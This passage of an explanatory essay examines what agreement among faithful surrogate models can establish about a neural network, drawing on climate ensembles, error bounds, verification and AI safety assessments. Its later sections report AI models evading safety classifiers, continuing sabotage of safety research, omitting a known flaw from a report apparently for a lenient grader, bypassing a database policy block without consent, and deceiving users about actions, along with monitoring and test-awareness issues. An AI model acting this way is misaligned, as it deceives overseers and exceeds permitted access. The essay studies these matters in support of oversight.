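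This explains why some agreement is informative even among models that are all false and share most of their assumptions, and why the differences between models matter more than their number. However, the method can eliminate an explanation only if someone has thought of it and modellers can build a model without the suspect assumption. In the group selection case, nobody could have ruled out the migrant pool as the cause by comparing models that all included it. Even when only the core remains, the comparison shows only that the core implies the result, and scientists still need evidence that the core describes the real system.

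### Agreement between climate models

Climate science is a large practical test of these ideas. A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Models can only approximate processes smaller than a cell, such as cloud formation, and research centres do this in different ways. Climate scientists compare results across a large group of models, called an ensemble. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) searched six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on agreement between models to increase confidence in a result. They argue that climate scientists had largely ignored the question of what such agreement means.

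In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered three ways in which agreement on a prediction could be significant.

Agreement among the models might mean that the prediction is likely to be true. This would follow if the ensemble probably contained at least one model accurate enough for that prediction, which is a weaker version of Orzack and Sober's first case. A good record on similar predictions would also support it. But modelling centres contribute the models they happen to have, so the ensemble is not a systematic sample of the possibilities. Scientists also cannot build up a long record of predictions about conditions several decades away.

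Agreement among false models might increase confidence in a prediction, but by Bayes' theorem it does so substantially only if the models would be much less likely to agree were the prediction false. Suppose the prediction starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and the models would agree on it with probability 0.9 if it were true. If they would agree on it with probability 0.1 if it were false, their agreement raises the prediction's probability to 90 per cent. If shared errors make them agree on a false prediction with probability 0.6, their agreement raises it to only 60 per cent.

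Finally, agreement might make the evidence more secure against the discovery of a mistake. If one model's treatment of clouds turned out to be wrong, a model with a different treatment could still support the prediction. This argument fails when the models share the mistake. Parker concluded that none of the three arguments works for interesting predictions about future climate from the models then in use, and called her findings "disappointing".

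Studies of how climate models are related support her concern about shared errors. David Masson and Reto Knutti's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2011) grouped models by their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall. Models from the same institution, successive versions of one model, and models from different centres with the same atmospheric component tended to produce similar patterns. Kuma and colleagues' *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023) instead used the models' documented history to sort 167 models into 12 main families, and found that members of a family often respond similarly to greenhouse gases.

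Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated how many independent models an ensemble is worth in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011). They compared the errors of 24 models in simulating twentieth-century climate and obtained an effective number between 7.5 and 9, depending on the method. By the simple formula for the effective number of surrogates, an average error correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 would reduce 24 models to that range. Removing models from the same centre did not eliminate the redundancy, because the similarities extended across the whole ensemble.

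An effective number of eight is much better than one, but it doesn't justify treating eight models that agree on a prediction as eight independent pieces of evidence for it. Pennell and Reichler measured errors in simulations of the past climate, and models might share more or fewer errors about the future. Models can also share a particular error. Most of them, for example, produce too strong a second band of tropical rain south of the equator in the Pacific. Scientists can identify this error by comparing the models with observations, which they can't yet do for the climate of 2080.

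*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) uses twentieth-century warming to defend agreement between models as confirmation. The climate models share a causal factor, the effect of greenhouse gases, differ in other parts that have their own independent support, and reproduce the observed warming. The paper argues that under those conditions, the models' agreement can increase confidence in the shared cause. This is stronger than agreement alone, and it meets Orzack and Sober's main complaint, because observations support both the models' parts and their results. The evidence that greenhouse gases are warming the planet also includes measurements and basic physics, so doubts about model agreement do not undermine it.

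Dethier argues more generally that models should be treated like experiments. Philosophers widely accept that suitably varied experiments confirm a hypothesis when they agree, and he sees no reason to deny this for suitably varied models. Critics can accept this principle and still deny that the models in a particular ensemble are varied enough, so their position is closer to his than it first appears.

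In a later paper, Dethier (2024) agrees with Parker about most questions in current climate modelling, but for a different reason. Scientists often have to choose between hypotheses that can both be true, such as overlapping ranges. If every model predicts between 3.1 and 3.4 degrees of warming, they all agree that warming will be between 2 and 4 degrees and between 3 and 5. Counting the models that agree therefore can't show which range has more support. Dethier makes an important exception for hypotheses that exclude each other, such as that a region will become wetter or that it will become drier, because a model that supports one counts against the other.

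## When a shared property belongs to the network

A simple surrogate family usually excludes the network, so every surrogate in S(ε) is wrong about the network on some inputs. This is Orzack and Sober's case in which all the models are false, and agreement alone doesn't show that the network has the property the surrogates share. But surrogates have an advantage over most scientific models, because the analyst can measure how far each one is from its target. For some properties, that distance limits how much the network can differ from the surrogate.

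### Group averages

Take a group of inputs that has probability P, such as loan applicants under 25. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the square of the surrogate's average error in the group is at most its mean squared mismatch there, which cannot exceed ε/P. The average outputs of the network f and the surrogate g therefore satisfy

| average of f in the group − average of g in the group | ≤ √(ε/P).

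In the two-input example, a tolerance of 1 per cent means ε = 0.038.

| Share of inputs in the group | Largest difference in average output |
|---|---|
| All | 0.19 |
| One in ten | 0.62 |
| One in a hundred | 1.95 |
| One in ten thousand | 19.5 |

The network's output has a standard deviation of 1.95, so the bound is informative for a group containing a tenth of the inputs but useless for a group containing one in ten thousand. It cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because a surrogate that is 19.5 too low throughout the rarest group and exact everywhere else has a mismatch of 0.038.

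A similar bound, √(ε/P₁ + ε/P₂), applies to the difference between two groups' averages. When each group contains half the inputs, the bound is 0.39. If the inputs are jointly normal, the surrogate x₁ + x₂ returns on average 3.03 more when x₁ is positive than when it is negative. Any network within 1 per cent of that surrogate must therefore return on average at least 2.64 more when x₁ is positive.

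These bounds need only one surrogate, and adding more narrows them only if the surrogates disagree. Suppose the surrogates' averages for a tenth of the inputs range from 2.0 to 2.4. The network's average is within 0.62 of each, so it lies between 1.78 and 2.62. If the surrogates' averages were all 2.2, the interval would be wider, from 1.58 to 2.82.

All the surrogates can be badly wrong about the same rare group of inputs. Suppose the network computes x₁ + x₂ but adds 10 for one input in ten thousand, with these inputs scattered so that no linear function can separate them from the rest. The jump adds only 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the mismatch of the surrogate x₁ + x₂, or 0.26 per cent of the output variance, so the surrogate still easily counts as faithful. Every other linear surrogate misses the jump too. The analyst may not notice, because a random sample of 1,000 test inputs has a 90 per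 cent chance of containing none of the affected ones.

### Slopes

A surrogate can closely match the network's outputs but not its slopes, even on common inputs. Suppose the network computes x₁ + x₂ + 0.1 sin(100x₁). The last term is a small, rapid ripple with a mean square of about 0.005, so x₁ + x₂ matches the network to within 0.13 per cent of the output variance. But the ripple's slope is 10 cos(100x₁), so the network's slope in x₁ swings between −9 and 11. The network's slope is negative at about 47 per cent of inputs, although every linear surrogate within the 1 per cent tolerance has a positive weight on x₁.

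Conclusions about larger steps are safer because the ripple can change the output by at most 0.2 between any two points. Raising x₁ by more than 0.2 therefore always raises the network's output. Attributions that average slopes along a path are also less sensitive to the ripple than the slope at one point. With a baseline of (0, 0), the integrated gradient for x₁ at (1, 1) is 0.95 with the ripple and 1 without it.

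Real networks have sharp changes of this kind. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers built from ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A map of such a network's slopes with respect to each pixel looks grainy. Popular methods smooth the map by explaining, in effect, a smoother surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the resulting "explanation gap" by comparing how much fine detail the two maps contain.

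They also trained networks with smoothed versions of ReLU. Across four image settings, sharper units led to more fine detail in the slope maps, which suggests that much of the graininess belongs to the network and is not noise in the explanation. But their measure only compares the overall level of detail, so two maps could have the same level and highlight different pixels.

### Dependence on a feature

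A surrogate can prove that a network uses a feature. Panin (2019) derives the conditions for this in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* ("metamodel" is another word for surrogate). The paper uses Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of a function's output among its inputs and their interactions. A feature's total-effect index is the average share of the variance that remains when all the other inputs are fixed.

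The relative mismatch is the mismatch divided by the variance of the network's output. If the inputs are independent, the surrogate's index for any feature differs from the network's by at most the square root of the relative mismatch. At a relative mismatch of 1 per cent, every surrogate index is therefore within 0.1 of the network's. For a feature the network does not use, the bound drops to the relative mismatch itself, here 0.01, so a surrogate index above 0.01 proves that the network uses the feature.

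If a network ignores x₁, its output is constant once the other inputs are fixed, so any variation of the surrogate with x₁ is error. This also holds for correlated inputs. In the two-input example, x₂ leaves 0.19 of the variance of x₁ unexplained, so if the network ignored x₁, a surrogate with weight w₁ would have a mismatch of at least 0.19w₁². That exceeds the tolerance of 0.038 for any weight above 0.45. The smallest weight on x₁ in the set is 0.55, so every surrogate in the set proves that the network depends on x₁.

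The absence of an effect is harder to establish. If a surrogate ignores a feature or interaction, Panin's bound shows only that the network's index for it is at most the relative mismatch. For example, the additive surrogate x₁ + x₂, fitted to the network x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂ with independent inputs, has no interaction and a relative mismatch of 4.3 per cent. The network's interaction can therefore account for at most 4.3 per cent of its output variance, and here it accounts for exactly that much.

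The indices also don't show the direction of an effect. Panin points out that x₁ and sin(2πx₁) have identical indices when x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, although the first rises steadily and the second rises and falls.

An analyst may have to estimate the indices from a sample. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) combines the resulting sampling error with a guaranteed limit on the surrogate's error to give confidence intervals for the original model's indices.

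### What carries over

The table lists what follows for the network when a surrogate within the tolerance has each property.

| Property of the surrogate | What follows for the network |
|---|---|
| A certain average output in a group | The same average, to within √(ε/P) |
| Dependence on a feature | Dependence, if the variation due to that feature exceeds the mismatch |
| Output never falls as a feature rises | A similar trend in the averages of large groups |
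| Absence of a certain behaviour | A limit on how common the behaviour is |
| A certain internal mechanism | Nothing |

If a surrogate lacks a behaviour, the network may still show it on a limited share of inputs, and that limit depends on how much the behaviour changes the output. A behaviour that moves the output at least δ away from the surrogate's can affect at most a share ε/δ² of inputs, the same limit as for the bank's credit scores. At ε = 0.038, a behaviour that moves the output by 10 can affect at most about one input in 2,600, but behaviour that rare can still matter.

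Even a perfect match in outputs does not determine the mechanism, as the network with two redundant units showed. Those units were copies of each other, but faithful circuits can also reach the same output by different calculations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs and six components. The network combines the components with "exclusive or" (XOR), which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

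| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | always 0 |

Duplicates cancel, so the network returns x₂. The component v₁ alone gives the same result on every input, and so does the pair v₂ and v₄, although the two circuits share no components. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 match the network exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats measuring one quantity and making a claim about another as a separate kind of error. For instance, researchers might show that a concept can be read from a network's activations and conclude that the network computes it. Inferring a mechanism from matching outputs is a similar mistake.

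### What faithful surrogates miss in practice

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs. The network had an R² of 0.87 against the actual costs, compared with 0.78 for a linear regression trained directly on the data and 0.67 for the surrogate. The network outperformed linear regression because it had learned something nonlinear. No linear surrogate can represent this, so comparing more of them would not have revealed it.

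But the surrogate's score of 0.67 is odd. If both linear models were least-squares fits and Eshbaugh scored everything on the same data, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would imply that adding a linear correction to the network could raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the surrogate. The scores also measure fit to the data, so the gap does not directly show how well the surrogate matches the network.

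Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices is more relevant to the network. The training data covered the middle 80 per cent of incomes, where the surrogate had an R² of about 0.65 against the network. R² was about the same in the highest-income tenth but fell to 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth. Part of the fall could be because the network's outputs were less spread out there, since R² divides the mismatch by that spread.

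If a new distribution makes no input more than c times as common as before, the mismatch can grow by at most a factor of c. Panin proves a related bound for Sobol' indices. But if the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred in the original, no such c exists, and surrogates that agreed with the network before can behave quite differently on those inputs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues show this with small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer networks on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether each network could predict the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions earlier. They then simplified the part of the second layer that determines which earlier brackets the network attends to. One method kept only the main directions of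 the vectors involved, and another replaced each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar ones.

With just four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original in nearly all cases with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Clustering also matched the original less well on these. An analyst who relied on the two methods' agreement would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

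A third simplification made the network attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention. It matched the original well on unfamiliar patterns but erred in the opposite direction on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better than the original.

The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the network needed for harder cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar effect in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two highest-variance directions of its internal representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. So the directions with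 the most variance are not always the ones the network needs.

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger networks to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java caused no clear drop. Agreement fell most when a network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, cut agreement on these predictions to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. These models are still small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences.

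### Exact surrogates and worst-case bounds

A surrogate that exactly matches the network's output on every input shares all its behaviour, including its slopes and rare jumps. Vidal and Ferry list compressing a model without changing its behaviour as one of the tasks that combinatorial optimisation can address. Many of these problems are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. An exact surrogate may also be too large to read.

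A weaker guarantee is that the surrogate's output is within δ of the network's everywhere in some region. Their averages over any group of inputs in that region then differ by at most δ, however rare the group. If the surrogate's output rises by more than 2δ between two of those inputs, the network's must rise too. Slopes at a point still do not carry over, because adding the ripple 0.1 sin(100x₁) changes the output by at most 0.1 but can change the slope by as much as 10.

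Software for verifying neural networks can establish such guarantees. Hadad and colleagues join a network and a candidate circuit into one model with a shared input, then use a verifier to prove that their outputs stay within δ of each other throughout a continuous region. They can also let components outside the circuit take any reachable values instead of fixing them at zero. In tests on image networks, even tiny changes to the input could make circuits that had seemed faithful under ordinary sampling stop matching the network. The proofs cover only the chosen regions, usually small neighbourhoods of particular inputs.

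In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to single layers of language models. They studied sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and a variant called transcoders, which imitate a computation inside the layer. For each sentence, they collected the layer's activations for altered versions of the text and bounded the surrogate's largest error in the region between those activations. The error in GPT-2 was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. A separate search for bad inputs found the same growth, so loose bounds alone don't explain it.

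Retraining one autoencoder for verification cut the bound by about 90 per cent. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 under altered inputs. Much of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time. Verifying the whole model at once is not yet feasible. Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful surrogate can still lack an important feature.

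### Compact proofs

An analyst can also use a simplified account of a network to prove something about the network itself. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. This account is approximate, so a proof has to allow for what the account leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts take the values that would reduce accuracy the most, then count the inputs on which the network would still be right, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

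| Proof | Proven accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 0.999 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Treat the network's three computational paths separately | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 0.702 | 2²¹ |

The second proof relies on a mathematical property of these transformers. If the network is right on certain related sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence, which means the proof has to check far fewer cases. The last proof takes about one-sixteenth as many operations as the second but guarantees much less. Its bound tended to be tighter for networks that the simplified account described more accurately.

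A wrong account can weaken the bound but cannot make it false, because the proof uses the worst case for everything the account leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for judging mechanistic explanations, whatever technique produced them. But a strong bound does not prove that an account is the only correct one. In the XOR example, the two circuits that share no component would each support a proof of perfect accuracy.

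Worst-case assumptions become more of a problem as the number of approximations grows. Gross and colleagues found that one matrix in their networks was very close to a much simpler one. But when they simplified each of the matrices that multiply to form it, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suggest that guarantees about typical errors might work better, though these would no longer be strict proofs. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition and other group operations, but writing the proofs by hand remains the main obstacle for larger models.

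### Testing the network directly

When the network is easy to query, the analyst can test a shared claim on it directly. The most informative inputs are often those where surrogates disagree. If two surrogates' outputs differ by d at some input, at least one of them must differ from the network's output by d/2 or more, so a query there will expose an error.

To test a claim that all the faithful surrogates share, the analyst can look just beyond the tolerance for the best surrogate that violates it. In the two-input example, the best surrogate that violates "w₁ is positive" is 1.9x₂, with a mismatch of 5 per cent. It predicts no change when x₁ rises and x₂ stays fixed, but the network's output rises by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so two queries are enough to reject it.

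A general claim about the network needs more queries. Suppose an analyst tests the claim that raising x₁ by 0.5 always raises the output, and finds no exception in n random inputs. The analyst can then be 95 per cent confident that exceptions make up less than about 3/n of the inputs, or 0.1 per cent for 3,000 tests. Unlike a conclusion based on agreement among linear surrogates, this result does not assume that the network resembles a linear model.

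Disagreement between surrogates cannot reveal an error that they all share. In the example with the rare jump of 10, no linear surrogate contains the jump, so their outputs don't indicate where to look. An analyst querying the network at random would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including one that is affected. But if the analyst suspects which inputs are affected and can generate them, the group's rarity no longer matters. Assuming the outputs vary as much within the group as elsewhere, 1,000 queries within it would estimate its average output with a standard error of about 0.06, whereas overall fidelity left that average uncertain by 19.5 in either direction.

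## Whether shared claims can support conclusions about safety

Four kinds of claim could matter to someone deciding whether to release a network: that it relies on a feature it should not use, that it does not rely on such a feature, that it never behaves harmfully on rare inputs, and that a particular goal or reason explains its behaviour. Agreement among faithful surrogates supports these claims to very different degrees.

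### Reliance on a forbidden feature

Suppose the law forbids a lender from using age. Its network computes x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is an applicant's age and x₂ is the length of their credit history, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.9. This is the two-input example again, so at a tolerance of 1 per cent every faithful linear surrogate gives age a weight of at least 0.55. Any one of these surrogates is enough to prove that the network uses age. Because they all include age, the lender also cannot defend itself by choosing a faithful linear surrogate that leaves it out.

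Investigators can also use the finding to choose what to test. For example, they can change the age on an application, keep the credit history the same, and check whether the score changes. They should run this test before they accuse anyone, because a shared positive finding can still be false if the surrogate family forces it, as when three-leaf trees show interactions in a network that has none.

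Now suppose that the network computes 2x₂ and ignores age. At 1 per cent, the weight on age ranges from −0.46 to 0.46 across the surrogates. A weight can hardly ever be exactly zero in all of them, because if a surrogate with zero weight is below the mismatch limit, so is one with a tiny enough weight. The analyst can therefore claim only that the effect of age is small. A faithful surrogate without age shows that, with credit history fixed, age accounts for at most 1 per cent of the variance in the network's output. But if that effect were confined to 1 per cent of applicants, it could shift each of their scores by about one standard deviation.

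Even a proof that the network does not use age would not show that it treats age groups alike. Credit history rises with age, so if the inputs are jointly normal, applicants who are one standard deviation older than average have a mean score 1.8 above the overall mean, and the standard deviation of scores is 2.

### Harmful behaviour on rare inputs

An average tolerance only weakly limits what a network does on rare inputs, and the behaviour that worries developers of language models can be very rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model in internal use caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. A surrogate that never made such attempts but otherwise copied the model perfectly would match more than 99.99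 per cent of its completions. Every surrogate in a set could share that omission and still meet a very strict tolerance.

Direct tests provide better evidence, but they also leave some uncertainty. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Opus 5 partly completed tasks in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. The model actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. If the samples are independent, the true rate in such tests could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. The institute adds that it tested only a limited range of scenarios, all about research sabotage.

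Testers also have to think of the right inputs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in July 2026, while the company's staff were using it, in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Clean results are even weaker evidence if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

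### Goals and reasons

Surrogates that match a network's outputs establish nothing about its goals, so the evidence has to come from the network's internal activity, which often doesn't identify a single explanation. In its work on Opus 5, for example, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activations at each token into a short description in words.

In one test, the model audited expenses and found that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the autoencoder produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

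Anyone can confirm that the note is missing by reading the report, but the explanation depends on the autoencoder. If five autoencoders trained from different seeds all described a lenient grader, the phrase would probably not be an accident of one training run. They could still share a tendency to describe some vaguer activity in terms of graders. Changing the activations and checking whether the note reappears would be more informative.

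Developers need the right explanation to know what to fix. In another test, a policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a production database, and the model used a workaround without asking for permission. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had already approved, though the user had not. If the model did believe this, Anthropic needs to improve how it keeps track of consent. If the model knew it had no approval, the problem is different. In either case, the workaround alone is reason enough to restrict the model's access until somebody finds out which explanation is right.

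### Stopping a release and justifying one

A single confirmed case can establish a claim of presence, but a claim of absence has to hold for every relevant input. Positive findings that all the surrogates share are therefore enough to justify an investigation, and sometimes a halt, while shared findings of absence only weakly support a release.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer needs to know little about a model to decide against releasing it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with the company's head of safety systems. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user. OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing why it did these things or how often it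 would do them in ordinary use. The evidence came from the model's behaviour, and surrogates would have added little to it.

Halting a project also has drawbacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security for training and evaluation caused OpenAI significant costs and delays. If every positive finding stopped a project, developers would have a strong incentive to stop looking, so a finding that rests on surrogates alone usually justifies a quick direct test before a halt.

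### The cost of an undecided verdict

Requiring every surrogate to agree prevents false claims, but it also leaves the analyst without a conclusion more often. Suppose a developer examines 1,000 networks, 100 of which have a serious flaw, and each analysis ends in one of three verdicts. The figures in the table are invented. The looser tolerance is more cautious because it admits more surrogates, all of which must agree.

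| Verdict | Tight tolerance: flawed | Tight tolerance: sound | Loose tolerance: flawed | Loose tolerance: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every surrogate shows the flaw | 40 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Surrogates disagree | 50 | 360 | 78 | 700 |
| No surrogate shows the flaw | 10 | 522 | 2 | 198 |

The loose tolerance gives only 4 wrong verdicts, compared with 28 under the tight one, but it leaves 778 networks undecided instead of 410.

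Suppose releasing a flawed network (a miss) is M times as harmful as holding back a sound one (a false alarm). The developer should then hold back a group of networks if M times the number of flawed ones exceeds the number of sound ones. Under the tight tolerance, the undecided group meets this condition when M is above 360/50 = 7.2. An undecided verdict should therefore count as a warning if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, but the developer can release the undecided networks if a miss is only five times as harmful.

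More caution does not always reduce the total loss. With M = 20, the developer releases only the networks in which no surrogate shows the flaw. The tight tolerance then produces 378 false alarms and 10 misses, for a total loss of 578, while the loose tolerance produces 702 false alarms and 2 misses, for a total of 742. With M = 60, the loose tolerance does better. Clean verdicts under the tight tolerance are no longer reliable enough to justify a release, so the developer has to hold back every network, for a total of 900. The loose tolerance still allows some releases, and its total is 822.

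An undecided verdict hardly changes the probability of a flaw. In the table, the probability rises from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent under the tight tolerance and stays at 10 per cent under the loose one. A developer who would not have released the network without an analysis should therefore not release it after an undecided verdict.

OpenAI applies a similar rule to its monitoring. According to Help Net Security, when an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation it covers.

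Cautious analysis can also leave claims that are true but don't help with the decision. In the lender's case, at a tolerance of 6 per cent, the surrogates all agree that age or credit history raises the score, but they don't all agree that age does. The law allows the lender to use credit history but not age, so a regulator can't tell from the shared claim whether the lender has broken the law. The regulator could find out by changing the age on a few applications and seeing whether the lender's scores change.

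### Interpretability in recent safety assessments

Developers have begun to organise their evidence into safety cases, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this form. It argues for a series of claims and grades them in words, rating unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training that these models received, and tests of their alignment. Each of the four reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how likely they are to fail together.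 They differ from one another more than surrogates from one family do. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken the evidence from earlier models about later ones.

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes in detail how Anthropic used interpretability. A Claude model read the autoencoder's descriptions alongside transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, and looked for internal activity that did not fit the stated reasoning or went beyond it. It then grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed the result. The themes included representations of tasks as graded tests, representations of invented facts as invented, and awareness that an action was destructive.

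This part of the assessment reports one autoencoder's readings, without comparing them with another decoder's or giving a range of interpretations. The activations came from an earlier snapshot of the model, not the released version. Because the transcripts had already been flagged, the themes do not show how common such activity is in ordinary use. The investigator and the model that grouped its findings belong to the same family as the model they studied, so they may share its blind spots. Many of the card's behavioural scores have 95 per cent confidence intervals, but these cover variation between test conversations, not the possibility that another decoder would describe the same activations differently.

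The procedure is a reasonable way to find leads, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that a model has no hidden aims. Anthropic presents it as one check on the reliability of a mainly behavioural assessment.

Behaviour has also driven the changes in the overall risk rating. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Opus 5. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, keeps that rating and refers to the August report for the argument.

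Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios as the company's most comprehensive alignment test, and adds that its alignment testing still has limits. Outside evaluators also examined the model, but their work may not bear on this rating. One of them, METR (2026), studied whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

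Commentary on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, suggests that the standard for these ratings is still unclear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. On biological risks, he asks what result would have led to a different decision. Researchers can answer the same question for a claim about surrogates by reporting its breaking point.

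OpenAI relies more openly on containment. The training guidelines it published in September 2026, covered in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It still could not fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on isolating the models.

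OpenAI's monitoring uses the models' internal activity. Help Net Security describes classifiers that inspect activations at every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which then examine the model's actions. Such a classifier is useful if its alarms often point to real violations, which the investigators can check, even if it doesn't provide the one correct explanation of the network. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that no violation occurred, unless OpenAI also knows how many violations the classifier misses.

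### Disagreement over relying on explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a case for optimism on the grounds that researchers can observe everything inside a network, intervene on any part of it and build randomised controls, which few other sciences can do with what they study. But it also argues that the most common interpretability tasks are not currently identifiable, and it cites researchers, including Rudin, who doubt that searching for the one true algorithm inside a network is feasible.

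The paper considers the view that the known failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. It replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a classifier's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. The reply is fair, but it implies that methods have improved, and a safety assessor has no reason to count an old method's failure against a new one that passes the relevant controls.

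Other researchers would choose the simplest of several equally faithful explanations. This can leave ties, and it is risky when the question is whether something harmful is present, because the simplest faithful surrogate often leaves out a rare behaviour.

The paper also discusses Bordt and colleagues, who treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. Such statistics are enough to support a claim about how outputs vary with inputs, but showing that a certain component causes a harmful action requires intervening on that component.

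The disagreement between realists and pragmatists matters less for assurance than it may seem. Both could accept an unexplained warning as a reason to run a test, but neither should accept a clean explanation in place of a test.

### What a defensible report contains

An analyst who bases a safety claim on surrogates has to tell readers what could have contradicted it. The table shows how this might look for the lender whose network computes x₁ + x₂.

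| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The score rises with age when credit history stays fixed |
| Surrogate family | Linear models of both inputs, including those with a zero or negative weight on age |
| Inputs | Generated applicants with the same correlation between age and credit history as real ones, 0.9 |
| Tolerance | 1 per cent of the output variance, fixed before fitting; the best surrogate has no mismatch |
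| Range | Weight on age from 0.55 to 1.45 |
| Breaking point | 5 per cent |
| Control | For a network that ignores age, 2x₂, the range is −0.46 to 0.46, so the method reports no reliance |
| Direct test | Raising age by 0.5 raised the score for all 3,000 random applicants, so exceptions are below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence |
| Use | Hold the network back and investigate; no conclusion about applicants unlike those tested |

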